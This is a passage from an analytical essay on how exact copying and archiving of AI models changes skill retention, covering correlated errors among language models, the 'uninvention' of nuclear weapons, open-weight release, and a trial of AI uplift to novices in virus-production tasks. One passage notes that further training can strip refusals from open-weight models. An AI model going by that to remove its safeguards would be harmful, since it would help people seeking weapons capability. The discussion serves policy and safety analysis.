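*What fully automated firms will look like* (Patel, 2025) applies these ideas to companies. Patel imagines Google with a million copies of its best engineers, "with all their skills, judgment, and tacit knowledge intact". Since a company could spread the cost of training over thousands of copies, it could afford to give each one several doctorates' worth of expertise. It could also copy whole teams that had worked well together, and a central model could absorb what all the copies learned. Patel calls the essay loose speculation and says he is only 25% sure it roughly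 describes how such firms will work.

Economists have begun to use similar terms. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, in *Transformative AI and Firms*, distinguish human tacit knowledge from "machine-tacit knowledge", which moves from one machine to another when somebody copies the weights. They also explain why this might matter so much to firms. An expert has only so many hours in a day, so companies arrange their hierarchies to keep routine problems away from her. If a company could run more copies of the expert whenever it needed them, it would have much less reason to ration her time. (Chatterji was OpenAI's chief economist when the paper appeared, but the company did not support the work.)

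Apart from Hinton, these writers mostly start with a machine that already has the skill. Patel, for instance, assumes that descendants of today's language models can do basically anything a person can. This is a reasonable way to study what copying would change, but it leaves out the data needed to learn the skill, and people need far less of it.

### Three separate benefits

Writers on this subject often combine three benefits of exact copying. Copying across workers gives a skill to many workers at once without teaching each one. Retention over time keeps the skill available after its first holders have gone or its use has stopped. Copying without loss makes a new worker as good as the one it came from. Patel relies on the first benefit when he spreads the training cost over thousands of copies, and on the other two when he says that every bit of tacit knowledge is perfectly preserved.

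One benefit can occur without the others. A company that runs 100,000 copies of a model for a year and then deletes it gets copying across workers but very little retention over time. An archive that stores a model nobody runs gets only retention. A company that distils its best model into a smaller one can run the smaller model in many places, but some of the skill is lost in copying.

Exact copying mainly affects the quality of the work. In Henrich's model, most learners fall short of the master, and a society needs many learners to produce a few who don't. A developer can instead train several models, test them and copy the best. How much this helps depends on how much better the best model is than a typical one. If every competent worker does a job about equally well, copying the best gains little. If one surgeon in a hundred has half the usual rate of complications, copying her skill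 exactly could save many lives, assuming her results come from her skill and not from her patients or team.

### A worked example

Suppose a person needs 10,000 hours of practice to master a job and then does it for 40 years. Suppose also that a model needs the equivalent of 100 million hours, 10,000 times as much, and that each trained copy then does as much work in a year as one person. These figures are illustrative and do not estimate any real model's requirements.

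If *D* is the amount of practice needed for training, *N* the number of workers it serves at once and *T* the number of years they work, the practice behind each year of skilled work is

*D* / (*N* · *T*)

For a person this is 10,000 / 40, or 250 hours. The table gives the figure for the model in different circumstances.

| Copies at work | Years in use | Practice per worker-year (hours) |
|---|---|---|
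| 1 | 40 | 2,500,000 |
| 10,000 | 40 | 250 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 5,000 |
| 200,000 | 2 | 250 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 50 |

If the model lasts 40 years, 10,000 working copies are enough for it to need only as much practice per year of work as people do. If developers have to retrain it from scratch every two years, matching people takes 200,000 copies. A million copies match people in about five months, and after two years they have needed a fifth as much practice per year of work as people do.

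Retention over time alone can't justify training a model, because a single copy would have to work for 400,000 years to match a person. Running many copies at once can justify training a model that lasts only two years, provided that enough people want the work done. For a common job such as answering customers' questions, whether the company can run a million copies matters much more than whether the model lasts two years or 40.

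Retention matters more in a small field. Suppose developers start with a general model already trained for other purposes, and need only another 1 million hours to teach it a speciality. Its copies must then do a total of 4,000 years of skilled work to match people. 2,000 copies could do that in two years, but a trade that needs only 100 specialists would take 40 years, so the model would have to keep the skill for decades.

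The example omits the time people spend keeping their skill up to date, through courses and learning from changes at work. If each person spent 100 hours a year on this, the human figure would rise from 250 to 350 hours, and a two-year model would need about 143,000 copies instead of 200,000. The example also assumes that all practice hours are equally expensive. An hour of an apprentice's time requires wages and often a teacher's time, whereas an hour's worth of existing text may cost a developer very little. But an hour of recorded surgery might cost far more than an hour of a trainee's time.

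Another omission is the cost of running each copy, which needs processors and electricity. If running a copy costs more than employing a trained person, including that person's share of training, adding copies will never repay the model's training. Hardware also limits the number of copies. Sotala calculated that a digital mind that took over as many home computers as the largest criminal networks of his time could run only about 12,000 copies of itself, even if each computer were 100 times as powerful as those of 2012. That figure depends heavily on his guess about how much computing a mind needs.

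Finally, retraining "from nothing" is a harsh assumption, because an archive of training data is also a form of retention over time. Developers who keep their data can reuse much of it, so they have to repeat the computation but don't have to collect all the experience again.

### What if the skill goes out of date?

A tax adviser's skill loses value whenever the law changes, unlike skill at multiplication. This loss makes long retention less valuable, and exact copying cannot prevent it. Suppose a model's skill loses 30% of its remaining value each year. Then 40 years of work are worth only about 3.3 years at full value, and about half of that value comes in the first two years. The model in the example would then need 120,000 copies instead of 10,000 to match people.

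This objection is therefore strong against retention over time but weak against copying across workers, because a company with a million copies can benefit from a skill before it goes out of date. Some old skills become useful again, as Fogbank production did, but nobody can predict which ones. The example suggests that a developer shouldn't count on distant uses to cover the cost of training.

### Experience that money cannot buy

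The example also assumes that 100 million hours of experience exist or that somebody can produce them. That is false for many skills, and a skill can't be copied until some learner has acquired it. If only 500 people in the world have a disease, no budget can provide the records of a million patients. Lockheed built just 250 TriStars, and Moscow physicists taught the sapphire measurement to their Glasgow colleagues in about three weeks.

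Hinton's method of pooling reduces the time learning takes, but not the total amount of experience it requires. If 10,000 copies share 100 million hours of practice equally, each does 10,000 hours, which takes about 14 months of work day and night. One copy would need more than 11,000 years. Pooling saves this time only if the copies can all practise at once. A farmer who wants to know how a new crop performs has to wait for the harvest, however many fields she plants. Chatterji and colleagues discuss a list by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of things that could hold back even very intelligent machines, including the need for data and the speed of the outside world.

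Developers can sometimes simulate the experience a model needs. AlphaZero could learn chess by playing against itself because a computer can apply the rules exactly. Simulated experience is less reliable when nobody knows the rules well enough, as with an unfamiliar disease or the behaviour of customers in a new market. A simulator of the Fogbank process would have left out the impurity.

Where experience is scarce, whoever has the records has an advantage that rivals can't easily copy. Patel makes this point about Tesla. Another carmaker could hire Tesla's engineers, or run equivalent AI engineers, but it would not get Tesla's self-driving model or the millions of hours of driving data behind it without stealing them. So even if expert labour becomes abundant, some expertise may remain limited to a few companies.

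### Could people recover the skill anyway?

Keeping a skill can't be worth much more than the cost of relearning it plus any harm done by the delay. The unplanned costs of the Fogbank episode came to $69 million. If officials in 1989 had seen a one-in-ten chance of needing the material again, avoiding those costs would have been worth about $7 million, and avoiding the planned ones too would have been worth somewhat more. This is a useful saving, but a country can manage without it. Retention would be worth much more for skills that nobody could recover, but few of the documented cases involve such skills.

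But a learner that needs more data to learn a skill also needs more to relearn it. In the example, people who forget the job have to practise for 10,000 hours each, while a model whose weights and training data have both been lost has to start again on 100 million hours. Human skills also tend to disappear gradually, and a few retired workers may be able to help others relearn them. Part of the value of exact retention to the model therefore comes from making up for its need for far more data than a person.

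Losing a model's weights matters less if the training data survive, because developers can train a new model on them. The skill is still available if only the weights survive. A company that keeps both is unlikely to have to gather the experience again.

### Do copies make the same mistakes?

When 100 people learn a job separately, they usually make somewhat different mistakes, so they can catch one another's errors. Exact copies of a model have the same weaknesses, so they are likely to fail on the same kinds of problem, even though their answers may differ.

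Sharing errors doesn't change their average number. Suppose 200,000 workers each make one decision a day and get 1% wrong. If their errors are independent, about 2,000 decisions go wrong every day. In the extreme case, where the workers are identical and all face the same problem each day, they make no errors for 99 days and get all 200,000 decisions wrong on the hundredth. A bank or hospital system that can cope with about 2,000 errors every day may not cope with 200,000 in one day.

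Several measurements suggest that even models from different companies often make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

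However, some wrong answers are so tempting that even people who had never met might agree on them. Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They tested 38 models on ten sets of questions and estimated how often each pair would make the same mistake by chance, given the two models' error rates and how attractive each wrong answer was to the other models. On their scale, 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 is the maximum. The pairs with the most similar writing scored 0.167 on average, and those with the least similar writing scored 0.086.

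Tieman and Markou judged similarity by how well a file-compression program could use one model's answers to shorten another's. Comparing the meanings of the answers was much less informative, since pairs with similar and dissimilar meanings both scored about 0.14. The shared errors are therefore real but smaller than the raw figures, and choosing models carefully may reduce them. They have not yet tested whether a team of dissimilar models performs better.

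Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what shared errors cost a group of models that vote. If *k* voters have an average correlation of *r* between their errors, they carry as much information as

*n* = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

independent voters. Kohli asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models of the same sort could never raise this above 2.6. With perfect correlation, *n* is always 1, however many copies vote.

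A majority vote of the nine models was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. Kohli calculated that nine independent voters with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and people were divided on some items, so a few of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. Still, Kohli found a similar shortage of independent votes in a different task, where the models judged which of two answers was better.

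The most direct evidence about repeated use of one model comes from programming. Engineers sometimes write several versions of a program and have them vote, so that a fault in one version does no harm. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tried this with 12 models on 224 problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Combining five versions raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and that figure fell below 30% when all the versions came from the same model. So repeated attempts by one model correct some mistakes, but fewer than attempts by different models.

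Other results vary with the subject. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because if three models all give an event a 30% chance and it happens, all three have the same large error, even if 30% was the best possible forecast. The human figure also comes from separate research, which may have used more predictable questions.

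Shared errors matter most when somebody relies on one worker to catch what another missed. Kim and colleagues found that when one model marks another's answers, it tends to accept mistakes that it makes itself. They also simulated 20 employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If every employer's preferences were random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview, compared with about 20% when each employer used a language model chosen at random. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, and careful human recruiters would have rejected them too, but a good applicant whom the models undervalue would have few other places to try.

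People share errors as well. In a 1980s experiment that Nogueira and colleagues discuss, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that separately written programs often failed on the same inputs. A developer who finds a shared error may be able to correct it in every copy of a model at once, while 200,000 people would each need retraining. But somebody has to notice the error first, and the correction may weaken other skills.

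A company can also reduce the risk by using several different models, but it would need more copies. In the worked example, five models trained separately from scratch would together need a million copies at work, instead of 200,000, to match people within two years. Models from different companies already share many errors, so the company might not gain much independence by using several.

### Can forgetting be useful?

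One benefit of organisational forgetting is that it gives recent experience more weight. In the forgetting equation, if output is steady and 96% of experience survives each month, half of a factory's remaining experience comes from the last 17 months. If the product changed a year ago, many of the factory's old habits will already have faded. A network trained equally on 20 years of records may do worse. If the rules changed two years ago, 90% of those records follow the old ones.

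But developers can choose what their model forgets. They can leave out old records or give them less weight, and still keep the earlier checkpoint in case the old rules return. A factory has less choice, since it loses whatever its departing workers knew. Keeping a skill also doesn't oblige anybody to use it. This objection therefore only slightly weakens the case for exact retention, although a company satisfied with a cheap old model may put off training a new one for too long.

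The stronger version of the objection is that exact copies lack variety. Tieman and Markou cite research finding that a varied group keeps alternative responses for when conditions change, whereas a uniform group can settle on one method that works well for the moment. Unlike new employees, exact copies don't bring in different habits. Developers can restore some variety by letting copies learn on the job, but then the copies are no longer exact.

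### Does poor sample efficiency keep AI from dangerous competence?

The worked example suggests that a model that needs 10,000 times as much practice as a person can still catch up with people at difficult tasks, wherever the data exist or developers can generate them. Poor sample efficiency makes the first copy expensive to train, but it does not limit how good that copy becomes or how many others follow. Inefficient learning is therefore a weak reason to doubt, as some people do, that AI will soon become dangerously competent at such tasks.

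A model can be dangerous even if it costs more than people doing the same work. A criminal group might use a model that cost far more to train than a human workforce if it wanted speed, secrecy or more workers than it could recruit. The group might not have to pay for the training at all, because a developer may already have paid for it in order to sell the model for ordinary work. The errors that copies of a model share also offer little protection, because an attacker who tries the same trick on a million targets may accept failing at most of them. Shared errors can be worse for a defender, whose systems can all have the same weakness if they run the same model.

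The claim still holds where data are scarce. In the first weeks of a new epidemic there are few cases to learn from, and running more copies of a model does not add any. Data are also scarce when feedback takes years, when experts leave no record of their work, or when an opponent changes tactics faster than anyone can collect examples. In these conditions a learner that needs few examples has an advantage, and a large stock of perfectly preserved skills may not help if none of them fits the problem.

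Even in unfamiliar situations, the amount of data needed to train a model from scratch is a poor guide to how quickly the trained model learns. People also find new situations difficult, and they too rely on years of earlier experience. GPT-6 Astra presumably trained on vastly more data than any person sees, but with a suitable harness it could work out each unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 game in a reasonable number of moves. The games give immediate feedback and failure is harmless, so its scores do not show that a model would adapt as quickly to an epidemic or a war.

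People can also help a machine acquire a skill because they need fewer examples to learn it themselves. Chatterji and colleagues retell the story of a bread-making machine that the Japanese company Matsushita tried to develop in 1985. The dough baked unevenly, and the engineers learned nothing useful from X-rays of their own loaves and a baker's. A software developer, Ikuko Tanaka, then spent months as an apprentice to the head baker at an Osaka hotel, practising the way he stretched and twisted the dough. She and the engineers needed another year to build the motion into the machine, but after that every machine could repeat it. A model may therefore be able to acquire a skill with very little data once a person has learned it and found a way to demonstrate it.

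## Can weapons know-how still be lost once a model holds it?

Most of the losses described so far were unwelcome, but many people would be glad if nobody knew how to make nuclear weapons. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that this knowledge could be partly lost if the designers left no successors, contrary to the usual view that an invention cannot be undone. Their argument assumes that skill disappears with the people who have it, but an archived model might preserve it.

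### How could anyone uninvent a weapon?

In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their work, the two sociologists accept that textbook physics will survive anything short of a social catastrophe. But they think building a weapon also takes tacit knowledge, which designers pass on by working alongside newcomers. If all design and production stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, this knowledge would die out. A later government would still have the documents and diagrams, but would have to relearn the rest by a process much like the original invention.

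MacKenzie and Spinardi claim only that nuclear weapons would be uninvented in "an important (though qualified) sense". A determined government could still reinvent them, but it would take longer, giving other countries more time to notice and respond.

Their evidence, reprinted with minor changes in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), begins with the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised a friend not to join it, because he thought designing the bomb would be easy once the nuclear material was available. The first plans called for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff was about 3,000. Much of the extra work was engineering the physicists had not foreseen. Some of it had other causes, such as an unexpected finding about one of the materials, so the growth in staff does not measure tacit knowledge alone.

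### What the designers said

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of American weapons laboratories. By then the designers had programs of up to a million lines that simulated a nuclear explosion. The designers said that these programs left out important physics and that they relied on their own judgement to decide which results to trust. They thought a prediction of a weapon's power was "pretty good" if it came within 25% of the measured value.

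A new weapons designer, even one with a background in the relevant physics, needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. Another tried to write a secret textbook of everything a designer needed to know, but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic".

The designers had a reason to emphasise their judgement. Governments were discussing a permanent ban on nuclear tests, and many designers opposed it, arguing that they needed tests to train their successors. However, neither the minority who favoured a ban nor the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs, denied that tacit knowledge mattered. A more serious limitation is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on advanced weapons, which leave little margin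 for error. Their experience may not apply to a cruder weapon.

### Did later countries have to start again?

If documents were enough, a country that had them should have been able to build a weapon much faster than the Americans did. The table gives approximate dates for the first five countries to test one.

| Country | Start | First test | Years | Help with the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None from an earlier programme |
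| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | A detailed description from a spy |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Some Soviet data, but not the promised prototype |

The Soviet Union and Britain both tried to copy the American bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given Soviet intelligence a diagram and description of it, yet the leader of the Soviet project recalled that his staff still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. The British had expected to avoid repeating most of the work done at Los Alamos, but the British scientists who had been there knew only parts of the process, and Britain ended up with a different design.

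These dates are weak evidence about skill, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, because every country also had to produce the nuclear material. Resources and urgency differed too. Britain had people with direct experience and still took longer than the Soviet Union, which had only documents but gave the project enormous priority. Some of the evidence also counts against the sociologists' argument. As far as they could tell, every country other than the United States that had held a nuclear test by 1995 succeeded with its first one. Three of the four that went on to develop a hydrogen bomb took that step faster than the Americans had.

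Two cases come closer to separating skill from materials. Livermore, a second American weapons laboratory, opened in 1952 with access to Los Alamos's documents and the national stock of nuclear material. Its first three tests failed or fell far short of expectations, and its first success came in March 1955. But Livermore had chosen to try new ideas instead of copying Los Alamos, so its failures may have been due more to its ambitions than to gaps in the documents.

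The other case is Pakistan. American officials said that China had given Pakistan the complete design of a tested weapon, but that Pakistani engineers still needed several years to master an important part of it. One official reportedly said that having a recipe does not mean "you can make a cake on the first try". The programme was secret, so outsiders cannot check this account.

From the 1970s, Iraq tried to make up for its lack of expertise in nuclear weapons by collecting the published literature, relevant computer programs and a good deal of specialised equipment from Western companies. It still had no finished design when the Gulf War ended the programme in 1991. An Israeli air raid had destroyed its planned source of material ten years earlier, but MacKenzie and Spinardi also report a shortage of skilled staff who could make the purchases work together.

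### Three decades without tests

The sociologists thought some uninvention might happen by accident. If governments kept their weapons but stopped testing them, designers would lose the experience that formed their judgement. The United States has not carried out a nuclear test since 1992, and a designer who was 30 then would be 64 now.

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson (2005), who had studied the designers at Livermore, reported that the scientists who stayed at the laboratories had turned to simulated testing and were trying to train a new generation "to maintain devices they cannot test". Some of their problems had become tiny. Replacing one glue with another in an old weapon could make a design team fear that it would no longer work. Other problems had become harder, such as interpreting test records that had spent decades in filing cabinets.

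Gusterson's account supports part of the uninvention argument, since people who learn to look after old weapons may not learn to design new ones. But it also suggests that a complete loss is less likely, because the laboratories still employ scientists, teach newcomers and keep records, and engineers recovered the process for making Fogbank when it was needed again. Accidentally losing confidence in advanced weapons is much more plausible than accidentally losing the ability to make any weapon at all.

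Later work on disarmament suggests that losing skill would help keep a country disarmed but could not do so alone. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) argues that a government makes disarmament hard to reverse by dismantling the whole system behind the weapons, including materials, institutions and people's tacit knowledge. Ritchie adds that the way people think about nuclear weapons would also have to change.

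### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory began an experiment to find out how much a small country could achieve without secret information. It asked physicists with recent doctorates to design a nuclear weapon from open literature (National Security Archive, 2025). Two started, a third joined in 1965, and one of the original two left in 1966. They could use the laboratory's computers, but they communicated with their supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody's facial expression could give them a hint.

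They finished after about three years and three person-years of work. The test of their design in April 1967 was hypothetical. James Frank, a veteran designer who edited the laboratory's report, later told them that their weapon would have been roughly as powerful, to an order of magnitude, as the Hiroshima bomb.

This is good evidence against the idea that design skill is lost when the designers die. The physicists reached a credible design without an experienced colleague to learn from. Unlike the wartime scientists, they knew that a bomb was possible and could read two decades of published research in related fields. Designers would still have both advantages after two generations without weapons.

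But nobody built the weapon, so the physicists did not have to obtain the material, manufacture the parts or discover why a part had failed, the tasks that had caused the Soviet and British engineers so much trouble. The report assumed that a country would have all the factories and laboratories needed for the work. Producing the nuclear material alone would take plants costing about $60 million at the prices of the time, and several hundred people to run them.

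Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it, because the laboratory had chosen these three from the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. He also thought that stolen blueprints would convey some basic facts but that understanding was much harder to transfer. The experiment and the sociologists' argument are therefore largely compatible. A country with very able people can recover a basic design from a library, but it has to learn manufacturing by doing it.

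### What an archived model would change

A model could weaken the uninvention argument in two ways. The simpler is by making public knowledge easier to use. The literature that the Livermore physicists read would survive a long period of disarmament, but a government would need talented people to find the relevant parts and understand them. A capable model that explained the literature would reduce the talent needed, even if it had not been trained on a designer's work.

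The other way is to preserve some of the designers' own judgement, which a weapons laboratory could do by training a model on its internal records before its last designers retired. The designer who abandoned his textbook could not put his judgement into words, but he would not need to if the records showed what he decided and in what circumstances. The customer-support system learned from the best agents in this way.

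Records of weapons designers' decisions probably exist. In the late 1980s, designers at Livermore received 150 to 200 requests a month per weapon type to decide whether a small flaw in a part mattered. That is around 2,000 decisions a year for each type, far too few to train a large network from scratch but perhaps enough to adapt a model already trained on some physics and engineering.

The resulting model would also copy the designers' mistakes. The laboratories could test only a few weapons, so most of these decisions reflect expert beliefs that may have been wrong. During a long ban on testing, nobody could correct the model's errors by experiment. The model would also be limited to what the records contained, so it might be unable to handle a change of equipment like the one at the Fogbank plant.

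Even an imperfect model would speed up relearning. The sociologists' argument depends on a gap of about two generations, because after a shorter one some experienced people would still be alive to teach. A saved model would not have this time limit. If its weights and the software to run them survived for sixty years, it could give the same advice as on the day its designers retired.

This makes it harder to verify any disarmament treaty that relies on expertise being lost. Inspectors can see a designer retire or a factory being demolished, but if a government deletes its model in front of them, they cannot prove that it kept no other copy.

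### Why nobody can recall open weights

A dangerous skill is much harder to remove from the world once a developer has published the weights of a model that has it. Once a company such as Moonshot AI has released a model openly, it can take down its own page, but it cannot delete other people's copies or see what they do with them.

Suppose 1,000 people have downloaded a model and its developer asks them all to delete it. If each has a 99% chance of complying, independently of the others, the chance that no copy remains is

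0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about 1 in 23,000. Some models have far more than 1,000 downloads, and people with bad intentions are the least likely to comply.

Training an open model to refuse dangerous requests gives limited protection, since anyone with the weights can train it further and weaken the refusals. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a stronger safeguard, because further training then has to supply the missing knowledge, not just weaken the refusals. But this won't stop someone who already has the material, and it may remove knowledge that doctors or scientists need.

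A developer that keeps its weights closed has more choices. It can check who is using the model, block some requests and withdraw the model if a danger emerges after release. It can also delete the weights, as Olle Häggström recommends for the most dangerous models. But these options last only until someone steals the weights, because a stolen copy is as hard to recall as a published one.

Open release lets independent researchers examine a model and preserves its useful skills if the company that built it fails or loses interest. It also preserves dangerous skills, which makes it a poor choice for a model that has them. A developer can publish closed weights later but can never withdraw open ones, so it has good reason to wait when it is unsure what a model can do.

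### Does the know-how reach human hands?

A model can hold an expert's knowledge without being able to make a beginner competent. The best test of this so far is reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), in which 153 people with very little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus.

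The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use it with the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which ran without the companies' usual safety filters. The participants received no laboratory training except in safety, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was completing the three central tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). These results show no sign that AI helped, but nine successes are too few to rule out a benefit. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that about 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it. At the success rate they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

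Other results were more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded in growing and maintaining cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group than in the other group reached the step.

Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI would make success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI may have made people somewhat less likely to succeed, or it may have more than doubled their chances. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which is another reason to treat the result as only suggestive.

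The participants' behaviour helps explain the modest effect. The models often gave wrong answers on the DNA assembly task, and beginners could not easily tell. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe.

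More than half the people without AI taught themselves to grow cells using the internet and repeated attempts. The researchers had expected this to be difficult without a mentor, because it depends on careful handling and on recognising healthy cells by eye. Tacit knowledge evidently varies a great deal in how hard it is to acquire alone, which is a problem for anyone who relies on it as a barrier.

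### What about newer models?

The models in the trial are more than a year old, so current ones may exceed its estimate. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the estimate as a worst case, because both the models and people's skill in using them were improving.

Developers' judgements have become more worrying. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, from June 2026, says that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons.

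This does not contradict the trial, because a well-resourced group, unlike a beginner working alone, may already have trained staff who can recognise a wrong answer and carry out a right one. A model could therefore help experts a good deal while doing little for novices, at least until it made fewer mistakes or taught better. Anthropic was assessing its own product, however, and outsiders cannot examine all the evidence behind its assessment.

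No published trial seems to have repeated the laboratory experiment with a 2026 model. A useful trial would include more people or easier tasks, so that more participants succeeded. It could also add a group with some laboratory training, to test whether AI helps people more once they can judge its advice.

### Which barriers remain?

Even if a model can explain anything in the published literature, people still need practice to do the hands-on work. In the trial, 144 of the 153 participants did not complete the central tasks, although they had eight weeks and unlimited attempts. Robots that have learned physical skills may eventually do some of this work, but published demonstrations involve much simpler tasks, such as folding laundry.

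Hong and colleagues also removed barriers that people would face outside the trial. They gave everyone an equipped laboratory and materials, and each task was separate, so nobody had to set up a laboratory or carry out a whole project. Advice from a model does not supply equipment or materials. A supplier can refuse an order or report it, and a government can require suppliers to check their customers.

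For nuclear weapons, materials are the greatest obstacle. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists what a country needs besides the will to build a weapon, including nuclear material, processing plants, money, several kinds of specialist, and institutions that can manage a large construction project. A model could replace some of the specialists' advice and perhaps help plan the work, but it could not replace the plants, which are expensive and hard to hide.

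A small group that obtained the material would avoid the largest of these obstacles, and the two sociologists never ruled out a crude weapon made by people willing to take short cuts. The remaining barrier would then be skill, where a model could help most. Governments can no longer count on dangerous know-how disappearing with its last practitioners, so they have more reason to guard the materials and equipment needed to use it.
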